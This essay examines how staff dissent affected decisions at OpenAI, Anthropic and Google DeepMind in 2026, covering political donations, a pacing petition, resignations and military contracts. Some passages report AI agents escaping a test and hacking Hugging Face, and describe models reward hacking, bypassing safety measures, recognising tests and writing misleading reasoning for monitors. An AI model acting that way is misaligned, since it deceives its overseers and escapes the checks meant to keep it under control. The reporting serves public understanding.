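A leader can also silence people by talking too much. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013), in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, found that leaders who felt more powerful tended to dominate conversation, which made them seem less open and hurt their teams' performance. This is a reason for some caution about Amodei's hour-long talks. His writing is less of a problem because a long Slack post doesn't use up anyone else's time to speak, though it could still make a two-line doubt look weak by comparison.

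### When open dissent should raise trust, and when it should lower it

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal asked people to design fair procedures and drew six criteria from the results. A fair procedure treats people consistently, keeps out the decision-maker's bias and self-interest, uses accurate information, allows appeals against bad decisions, represents everyone affected, and meets ordinary ethical standards, which rule out deception.

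Open channels do well on representation, since anyone can post. They do badly on self-interest, because the people deciding whether to release a model may still profit from it. The appeals criterion puts leaders in a difficult position, because critics of open dissent complain that staff keep reopening decisions, but a procedure that never lets them do so will seem less fair. A limited right of appeal, for instance when someone has new evidence, might satisfy both sides.

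Together with the experiments, these criteria suggest what to look for at a particular company:

| What to check | Staff should trust leaders more if | Staff should trust leaders less if |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | They can object while leaders are still deciding | They hear of a decision only when leaders announce it |
| Reply | Leaders answer the objection and explain the final decision | Leaders reply warmly but give no reasons |
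| Influence | Some objections visibly change plans | Leaders ask for views again and again and never change anything |
| Equal treatment | A junior employee's good argument gets a proper answer | Only people the company can't afford to lose get one |
| Aftermath | Objectors go on getting good projects and promotions | Objectors' careers suffer, even without an official punishment |
| Honesty | Later events bear out what leaders told staff | Staff find that the reasons leaders gave were untrue |

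Some of these conditions matter more than others. Staff who catch a leader lying will probably discount every later explanation, so good replies can't make up for dishonesty. Whether staff influence any one decision matters less than whether they have influence over a year or two, because it takes that long to tell whether an objector was just unlucky or the consultation was pointless. The last two rows also take time to check.

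The table covers only employees' trust in their leaders, not their trust in one another or their leaders' trust in them.

A lab could test the claim properly by confidentially asking staff how much they trust its leaders before a contested decision and again some months later. The most informative answers would come from those who objected and were overruled. If their trust held up better than that of people who disagreed but never said so, Avasare would have a good but not conclusive case, since people who speak up may have trusted their leaders more to begin with.

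## When staff objections changed company decisions

Staff may keep trusting their leaders after losing an argument, but probably not if they never win one. In 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to win several times. OpenAI's president stopped funding a political group that many employees disliked, OpenAI endorsed stricter state laws, and Anthropic delayed training a model. These changes all followed staff objections, but the leaders had other reasons to change course and might have done so anyway.

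### Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

The best-documented case is about political money and involves Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in 2025. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates' campaigns. Leading the Future supports candidates who favour the AI industry and campaigns against some who want to regulate it more strictly. It says it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation.

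According to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026), Leading the Future said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They paid the first half. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* cites federal records showing that each of them gave $12.5 million, and that they gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. In February 2026 Leading the Future told The New York Times that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but it had not arrived by the end of June.

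Brockman said the money was personal, but some employees saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees took their concerns to the company's global affairs team. In May they had a tense meeting with the team's head, Chris Lehane, and pressed OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. This description of the meeting comes from one unnamed employee. Lehane had himself advised on setting up the super PAC.

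Lovely reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a public statement to staff on 1 June. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published the same day, that it had given nothing to any super PAC, did not direct Leading the Future, and let no outside political group speak for it. It also criticised "astroturfing", which means disguising an organised campaign as a popular movement.

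Some employees were pleased. Jason Wolfe, who works on AI alignment, welcomed the statement and disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, said staff could now show the statement to people who work in Congress.

Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly, and the Times reported it only on 30 September.

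### What changed Brockman's mind

Lovely's headline credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down. They may have done, but the order of events makes this less certain.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2025 | The Brockmans pay Leading the Future $25 million |
| End of March 2026 | The deadline that the group had given for a second $25 million passes |
| May | Employees question Lehane, and Brockman says in an interview that he disagrees with some of the group's spending |
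| 1 June | OpenAI publishes its statement |
| About 11 June | Brockman tells staff that he has no plans to give more |
| July | Reporters reveal that OpenAI employees have funded a rival super PAC |
| 30 September | The Times reports Brockman's decision |

The second payment was already more than a month late when employees met Lehane. Brockman may have had doubts before then, employees may have complained earlier, or the payment may have just been slow. Brockman's remarks in the May interview suggest he had objections of his own. If he was already reluctant to pay, he might have needed only a little pressure from colleagues, or might have welcomed their unhappiness as a polite reason to stop.

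Brockman's Slack message is the best evidence that staff influenced him, because he wrote about the effect on "people here". But he was writing to those same people and had good reason to sound sympathetic. He didn't say they had changed his views on regulation. As far as the message shows, they persuaded him that the donations were causing trouble at work, not that the donations were wrong. The words "at this time" also left him free to give again.

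Two other possible explanations involve events that came after Brockman sent his message in June. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports the decision alongside a wider backlash. About 100 Democratic campaign workers had urged their party to refuse the group's money, and OpenAI had admitted that its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The hack became public in July and the campaign workers wrote in September, so neither can explain the message, but they could explain why he didn't change his mind again. Public hostility to AI and data centres had been growing for longer and might have influenced him from the start.

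Employees' own donations are also hard to credit with changing Brockman's mind. The Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC the employees supported, said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had led to his reversal. But the group has an interest in sharing the credit, and its employee donors became news a month after Brockman had told staff he was stopping.

The case that staff influenced the June statement is stronger. Employees had asked OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, and within weeks it did, after showing them the text. But there was outside pressure here too. On 28 May Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, criticised a requirement for independent audits in an Illinois bill. The same day Brockman had to deny publicly that OpenAI was funding the super PAC. The company would have had some reason to publish a statement that week even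 if no employees had complained.

The statement also left out things that employees would probably have wanted to know, such as Lehane's advice to the founders of Leading the Future. A month earlier, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had provided any money, and Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman. Still, an employee who felt reassured on 1 June and then read Leamer's messages might have trusted OpenAI's leaders less than before the statement.

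### Employees who funded the other side

The statement didn't end the dispute. In July, Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who want tighter safety rules for frontier developers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that. Three others gave $5,000 each, including Wolfe, who had been pleased with the statement. The Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, about 1% of the $75.8 million that Leading the Future had received.

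Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI engineer, also gave $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Alex Bores, a New York politician who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president had helped fund, spent about $8.2 million against Bores, who narrowly lost.

Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, called this a schism that put the employees on the same side as their company's main competitor. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, gave Fearn a description more flattering to OpenAI, saying the donations suggested that employees felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". Both descriptions could be right. An employee who gives money under their own name to defeat the president's political project must be fairly confident of keeping their job. That confidence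 is a form of psychological safety, but it hardly shows that employees and leaders agreed on the company's aims.

Seven donors are also too few to show how divided OpenAI was. Most employees gave nothing, and some of them may have agreed with Brockman or thought his money was his own business. The dispute is also an odd test of organisational alignment, because nobody had to carry out Brockman's donation. Under "disagree and commit", an engineer who loses an argument about a product has to help build it, but one who disliked the donation could keep doing the same job and give money to the other side.

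### OpenAI's support for state laws

OpenAI's own policy matters more for this question because the company set it and some staff had to carry it out. In the spring, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. Employees told the global affairs team that they were disappointed. Within weeks, OpenAI had dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. It later gave last-minute support to California's auditing bill.

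Researchers credit their own pressure for this shift, while the spokesperson who spoke to Curi credited what OpenAI sees in its own technology. These explanations overlap, because OpenAI's executives learn what its models can do largely from its researchers. A researcher who warns that a model is getting dangerous and also argues for independent audits provides both the technical evidence and the dissent. The remaining disagreement is about whether executives would have drawn the same conclusion if the researchers had reported their results but said nothing about the law.

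The company's explanation seems to fit California better than Illinois. In October, Curi described the California endorsement as recent, so OpenAI had probably already dealt with the Hugging Face hack before making it, and the hack was a strong reason to accept outside auditors. OpenAI changed its position on Illinois before the hack became public. Executives may have seen worrying results by then that outsiders hadn't, but the spokesperson didn't name any. Employee influence is also more plausible in Illinois because OpenAI gave up its position there soon after employees objected to it.

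Leading the Future, a super PAC, moved in the same direction as OpenAI, which makes it harder to credit staff objections for OpenAI's shift. In 2025 the super PAC and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws. In 2026 Build American AI endorsed SB 315, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act despite having spent millions against its sponsor, Bores. Neither group had a few hundred safety researchers whose objections it needed to address. If the groups shifted because the politics of AI had changed, OpenAI could have shifted for the same reason. But Build American AI endorsed SB 315 only after OpenAI had, and after the bill had passed, so it may have been following OpenAI.

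OpenAI also had a strategic reason. It suggested that SB 315, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could set the standard for federal law, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism". A few similar state laws would suit the company better than fifty different ones, and it could reach that view without any researcher raising the subject.

Staff probably sped up OpenAI's change of position and may have decided which Illinois bill it supported. Whether this united the company is less clear, because every employee who has described the episode was on the winning side. Someone on the policy team presumably spent weeks working for the liability bill before the company abandoned it, but nobody has reported what that person thought of the researchers afterwards.

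### A petition that leaders signed too

In late July, employees across the industry published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI systems may soon automate AI research and make progress too fast for people to understand or control. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing such progress, but they did not ask any company to slow down.

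The list of signers had 1,134 names or anonymous entries in a copy saved on 28 July by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,300 in September. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give the number from OpenAI as 394. They are the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, and they credit Jasmine Wang with coining the term "pacing".

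Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI supported the petition, though its many staff signatures can make it look like a revolt. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, several of the company's other founders and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies had also endorsed it. An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with the chief executive, not dissenting.

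Leaders could sign easily because the statement required so little of them. People who wanted training to stop that week and people who only wanted the option to stop later could all sign it. The statement even gave leaders a reason to keep going, since it described each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same bind, in which leading figures increasingly agreed that a slowdown might be necessary but no lab could risk slowing down first. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed with a comment that he would also like labs to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government got involved.

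Nearly a quarter of the entries on the 28 July list were anonymous, which is surprising for a petition that a chief executive had signed. Some employees might have been afraid, worked for companies whose leaders hadn't signed, or just not wanted strangers to find their names. The list doesn't reliably measure support either. If Anthropic still had about 2,500 employees, around a fifth of them had signed by then, and the others could have been opposed, indifferent or away.

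It is hard to identify a company decision that the petition changed. In September Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training during investigations, and attributed this partly to the growing concern that the petition expressed. But the investigations followed incidents in which AI systems had behaved dangerously, and a company whose agents have just broken into another firm's computers has reason to pause even without a petition. Short of changing a decision, the petition may have made a pause easier to defend to colleagues and investors. It may also have given executives terms for discussing one, since Amodei argued for industry-wide "pacing" in an essay that month.

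### Disagreement over what to do now

Agreement on the petition didn't extend to the companies' own models. The Financial Times reported a rift in September, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. By then some senior people were voicing much the same fears as their staff. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Pachocki warned the day before the resignation that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, and said he expected developers to slow their work voluntarily. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe", quoting Amodei's essay.

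The two sides mostly agreed about the danger but disagreed about how much to give up because of it. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), the Axios investigation that Wright summarised, lists three options that people at the companies were debating in November: releasing new frontier models once they had made them safe enough, keeping the models for internal use, or no longer training new ones. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be made safe enough to release. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

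These employees had technical reasons. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by bypassing a safety measure. Researchers used to catch some of this cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models now show less of their reasoning and sometimes write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. A test result that would once have settled an argument about a release is therefore less convincing, because a model that passes may have recognised the test.

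An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

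Neither reply shows that the staff won any concessions. OpenAI's requirements could have come from its executives, its safety teams or what the company learned that summer, and Mills doesn't report who proposed them.

### Anthropic's delay

Six days after the Axios report, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and AI alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research would continue.

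The spokesperson told Mills about a pretraining delay, apparently the same one, before the Axios report came out. The report included the decision, so anonymous employees can't have used it to embarrass Amodei into acting, though reading the two in order might suggest that. The months of internal argument behind the report could still have led to the decision.

Amodei had also committed himself to something like this well before November. He signed the petition in July and argued for pacing in an essay in September. According to Wright, just after Anthropic's stock market listing in November, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Hubinger's warnings that AI might wipe out humanity preceded the September essay and might have affected its timing, but they can hardly have converted Amodei, since he had signed the petition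 in July.

Some of this may also not be dissent. If Hubinger's team tells Amodei that a model needs six more weeks of safety work, it is doing its job. The delay would count as a success for open dissent if leaders had planned to start in December and colleagues had argued them out of it, but Anthropic hasn't said whether this happened. An employee survey, a worried security team or a channel full of complaints could each have led to the same announcement.

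Still, the delay is some evidence about Anthropic's leaders. With the old training pledge gone, staff depend on those leaders' judgement about when to stop. They did stop, at least for a while, during a race with OpenAI and within weeks of acquiring public shareholders. An employee who doubted that they would ever stop under such pressure has some reason to trust them more.

The company may have given up little, however. In a response to the essay, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay might still satisfy a researcher who thinks the problems are fixable and wanted time to work on them. A colleague who wants all training to stop has gained almost nothing, and may now find it harder to persuade others because the company can point to the delay. So the delay could raise trust in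 Amodei on one side of the rift without narrowing it. We should learn more in January, when Amodei will have to say whether the work is finished or needs longer.

### Researchers and the Pentagon

The claim that researchers influenced Anthropic's dealings with the US military is the least supported of all. It rests on one sentence in Curi's article, and Curi doesn't say whether the researchers objected to particular terms, threatened to resign or simply took up executives' time, or whether any clause changed as a result.

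In February, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its technology for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and Axios suggested that the signatures might push those companies to set the same limits. The signers were dissenting from their own leaders, or at least warning them, while giving Anthropic's leaders outside support.

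Anthropic had announced its limits before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused them. Anthropic's own researchers could have shaped the limits earlier, or made them harder to relax later, when the company wanted an agreement. But a deal also needed the consent of officials who had just quarrelled with Anthropic, and they could have delayed it whatever the researchers did.

If the researchers did hold Anthropic to its limits, they were supporting a position Amodei had publicly defended against officials who wanted him to abandon it. Such dissent might well bring a company together, because the objectors can say they are only asking leaders to keep their word. It would also annoy any executive who thought it fair to weaken the promise slightly for peace with the government.

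## What researchers do after losing an argument

"Disagree and commit" assumes that people accept a defeat once their leaders have heard them out. But a researcher who loses an argument about safety or weapons can also keep objecting, leave quietly, or leave and publicly explain why. The famous resignations do not test this assumption well, because in most cases either the leaders never gave the objector a proper answer or nobody outside the company knows what answer they gave.

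### The split that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research when he left at the end of 2020. Sutskever's memo described a power struggle with Greg Brockman, but Amodei gave a more idealistic account to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024. He said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

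He and his colleagues left quietly. OpenAI announced their departure in friendly terms and said their new project would probably focus more on research than on products. That project was Anthropic, which has presented itself as the more responsible company ever since (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Theirs was the quietest departure discussed here, but it did OpenAI the most lasting harm because it created a major rival and gave later dissenters somewhere to go.

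Amodei's advice to Fridman is in tension with the culture he has built. He encourages employees to contradict him, yet when he disagreed with his own chief executive, he decided that arguing was a waste of time. The two positions are compatible if open argument is for people who share an aim but disagree about how to reach it. In that case, people who reject the basic plan will leave even if their leaders listen well.

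### OpenAI's safety researchers in 2024

Jan Leike is a better example of someone who argued for a long time and lost. He and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both resigned in May 2024. Sutskever left with polite thanks, but Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

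Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. By then Leike had left and OpenAI was dissolving his team. Leike joined Anthropic later that month. His case resembles the frustration effect of being consulted and repeatedly ignored. He could also measure the company against a specific promise, so kind words about safety were unlikely to keep him.

In the same week, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, had left in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. He refused to sign, although he thought this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

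Altman said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. The company withdrew the terms within days and released most former employees from them.

These terms make OpenAI's earlier departures hard to interpret. Someone who lost an argument in 2022, left and never complained may have accepted the decision, or may have been protecting their savings. A rise in public resignations since 2024 doesn't prove that researchers have become unhappier, because people who leave can now speak more freely. The terms also gave employees who stayed a reason to doubt any claim by their leaders to welcome criticism, because the company gave people a financial reason to stop criticizing it when they left.

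### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team and left in February 2026. In his farewell letter, *Why I Left Anthropic* (2026), he thanked his colleagues for their kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions, and said he had achieved what he wanted there. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and seen Anthropic put them into use. He planned to write and perhaps take a poetry degree.

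The criticism takes up two sentences. Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in wider society and in Anthropic, where he said people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. In a footnote he mentioned two internal documents that explained this in more detail, which his confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing. One of them was about strengthening the company's safety mission through "internal transparency and accountability".

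The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took the letter to suggest that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. That goes further than Sharma did. He wrote that living up to values is hard and that the organisation was under pressure, but he didn't say it used to do better. Anthropic dropped its pledge on training in the same month, but he didn't mention the pledge.

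Sharma seems to have used the internal channels that defenders of open dissent recommend. He wrote down his concerns and proposed changes. He was especially proud of his recent work on transparency inside the company, so he may have won part of the argument. He still left, on good terms. Whether he left because he lost the rest of the argument depends on how leaders responded to what he wrote, which only people at Anthropic can know.

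### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, left Anthropic far more publicly. On 8 September he published seven posts on X accusing both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

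There is little sign that Anthropic failed to listen to Coxon, though people often treat him as if it had. In his interview with Axios, he described no argument inside the company that he had lost. He said he had worked there for just four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later because, he said, a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

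It's also doubtful that a better hearing would have kept him. Coxon wrote in a post that the endgame of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (quoted by the technology blogger paddo, 2026, in *I Agree With Jacob*). To people who believe this, a long and fair debate in Amodei's channel is part of the problem, since in their view the people debating have no right to decide. Procedural justice can reconcile people to losing only if they accept the procedure as the right one.

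Anthropic's formal reply was bland. A spokesperson said the company had always been open about "unprecedented risks" and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Five days after the resignation, Amodei went much further, telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

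Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but not about what to do, as paddo points out. Coxon thought the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models. Amodei had just published an essay in which pacing did not mean halting training. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was a fair description in mid-September, but it now looks too harsh because Anthropic later delayed pretraining. The delay is much less than Coxon wanted.

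Altman had responded to Leike in much the same way two years earlier. Agreeing with someone who has just resigned makes a leader look honest and may reassure those who remain. It also ends the conversation, because the person who left has no further chance to ask what the leader will do about the criticism.

### When colleagues endorse a resignation

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who runs another safety team there, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks and a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo.

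One could take this as a sign that trust inside Anthropic had broken down. If senior safety researchers could change the company's direction by talking to Amodei, they would have less reason to tell millions of strangers that it had no plan. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly treated Hubinger's post as the first time someone senior had honestly described the gap between the company's warnings and its conduct.

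Coxon's main accusation was that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, and Hubinger came closer to denying this than endorsing it. In the longer version of the statement, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger wrote that "Anthropic is trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger therefore trusted the company's intentions but doubted its ability to succeed. Marks was closer to Coxon's view, saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

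Employees at Anthropic had probably heard most of this before. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence* notes that Coxon and Amodei had both signed the pacing petition in July. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) quotes Coxon's complaint about secrecy, that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He was accusing them of being more frank with colleagues than with the public. Mowshowitz called the replies a "preference cascade", in which people reveal what they already believed once they see others do so. If so, the replies mostly revealed those beliefs to outsiders.

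The endorsements mainly show that Hubinger and Marks trusted Anthropic's leaders not to punish them, though Marks took the precaution of writing in a personal capacity. Few companies about to go public could count on such trust. The endorsements are weaker evidence about junior staff, who are easier to replace.

The endorsements may have mattered more to Coxon than to Anthropic. By paddo's count, Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, against 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's. Paddo credits the colleagues who confirmed it. That is plausible, but two other events may also have drawn attention: The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts, and OpenAI had released a striking new model the week before. Still, a company can normally dismiss the opinion of one person who resigns as a grudge, and this is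 much harder when people who have chosen to stay say the same thing.

### Google DeepMind and the Pentagon

Staff at Google DeepMind first argued for months, and clearly lost. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised not to use the lab's technology for military purposes. In 2018, after employees protested a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. DeepMind and its founders also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

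GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that 200 employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter in May 2024 asking it to give up military contracts. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful" uses of their models. Alex Turner, a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, tried to stop Google from agreeing. In his essay about the campaign, Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, recounts almost every method open to an employee:

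1. In February he emailed Sundar Pichai, Demis Hassabis (then DeepMind's chief executive) and the head of Google Cloud about a related issue, Google's work for immigration enforcement. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, had suggested it. None of them replied.
2. He posted in a discussion channel open to all of DeepMind, asking Google to "stand strong with Anthropic" against the Pentagon. More than 125 colleagues added a heart.
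3. He wrote privately to people who had added hearts and asked them to sign a petition to Dean. About 250 employees signed within a day or two.
4. In March he persuaded Dean and several colleagues to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, and had lunch with Dean.
5. On 1 April he offered Hassabis a 25-page proposal for rules on military AI, which he had written during his holidays.

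The proposal was fairly moderate. It would have allowed missile defence and most intelligence work, but required human control over each use of force and barred AI from profiling people who weren't already under investigation. A seven-member review body would have advised on contracts, with two seats for Google Cloud and a ten-day limit on any delay. Google would not have had to follow its advice, but AI staff would have learned from an annual report when leaders overrode it.

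Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited but said an answer would take months. Turner asked the two senior staff for a yes or no and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They didn't reply. At 11:45 one night in late April, he learned from a group chat on Signal that Google had signed.

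The contract stated that Google's AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also said that Google had no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Turner resigned in June.

Turner, a research scientist, could have lunch with the chief scientist and get a reply from the chief executive, which is probably more access than most people have at a company of Google's size. But he got no explanation. If Hassabis or the policy staff had told him why the proposal wouldn't work, he might still have left, since he thought the contract would help kill people. Colleagues who cared less about the issue might have accepted an explanation, but they didn't get one either.

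The reassurances were probably worse than the silence. Throughout March, senior managers told Turner that leaders shared his concerns and wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. He didn't believe them and wrote a memo explaining why Google would give in. The managers may have been sincere, but once Google signed, anyone who had repeated their assurances to worried colleagues looked either dishonest or badly informed.

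Hassabis then told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles" and that they had always been about whether benefits substantially outweighed harms. On his last day, Turner pointed out in the staff channel that Hassabis had co-written the announcement removing the bans, and many colleagues said they were disappointed. Hassabis could argue that he meant the reasoning behind the principles and not the list of banned uses, but an employee who had joined because of the list would find that hard to accept.

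Turner is telling his own story. He doesn't quote private conversations without permission, and he asks readers to give less weight to descriptions they can't check. He admits the policy team might have had a legitimate reason for its silence. But the dated messages and published proposal make his account easier to check than Sharma's or Coxon's.

Google's managers defended the deal to staff by saying that access to its commercial models on "industry-standard" terms was a responsible way to support national security. In February, the company had also withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg found records of an internal ethics review behind the decision, but Google officially blamed a lack of resources. If the review was the real reason, Google missed a good chance to show its employees that ethical concerns could change its decisions.

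### Discouraging argument at Google

The DeepMind dispute suggests that Pichai's 2024 memo asking staff to argue less didn't work. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that more than 580 Google employees signed an open letter to Pichai about the Pentagon deal. In May a group in London began the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service.

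Some of the argument had moved to where leaders couldn't see or answer it. Turner believed that Google disapproved of organising in large internal channels, so he used the hearts to find supporters and approached them one by one. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android who also resigned, complained that none of this was "being debated or communicated within the company", according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026). He presumably meant that management wasn't debating it, since staff plainly were.

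The dispute also partly supports the concern that open dissent drives away partners. The New York Times reported in March that employees' signatures on the legal brief had made some Pentagon officials more reluctant to rely on Google. The officials remembered that Google had dropped Project Maven after protests and feared it would back out again. Their reluctance didn't last, and the Pentagon signed with Google within about six weeks.

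### People who lose and stay

Turner knew of just one other person, Mayrhofer, who had left over the deal. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) says only that "multiple" employees had publicly given the deal as their reason for leaving. Even if a dozen people resigned, that would be about 2% of the number who signed the letter. Most people who lose an argument at an AI lab evidently stay, at least for a while, and resignations attract attention partly because they are rare.

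But researchers who stay haven't necessarily accepted defeat. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, stayed and publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". The union's organisers stayed to gain more power over the next decision. Other signers may have decided that Google had made a reasonable compromise, or may have needed the salary. A count of who is still employed doesn't distinguish between them.

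Hassabis has made a case for staying. After failing to win DeepMind legal independence from Google, he decided to build trust with its leaders so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up. Turner replies that the Pentagon contract was the obvious place to use this influence, and it contained no binding concession. That is a strong objection, although nobody can know what Google would have signed without Hassabis there. A researcher who stays to have influence should probably decide in advance what would show that they don't have any.

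| Who | What they objected to | How they raised it | How leaders answered | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2020 | How OpenAI was run, and its vision | Among executives | Altman took no firm position, by Sutskever's account | Left quietly and founded a rival |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Products coming before safety | Long disagreement with leaders | Altman agreed with him after he resigned | Left in public and joined Anthropic |
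| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | Internal documents | Unknown outside the company | Left with a mostly warm public letter |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, 2026 | The Pentagon deal | Staff channel, petition and proposal | Reassurance, then silence | Left in public |
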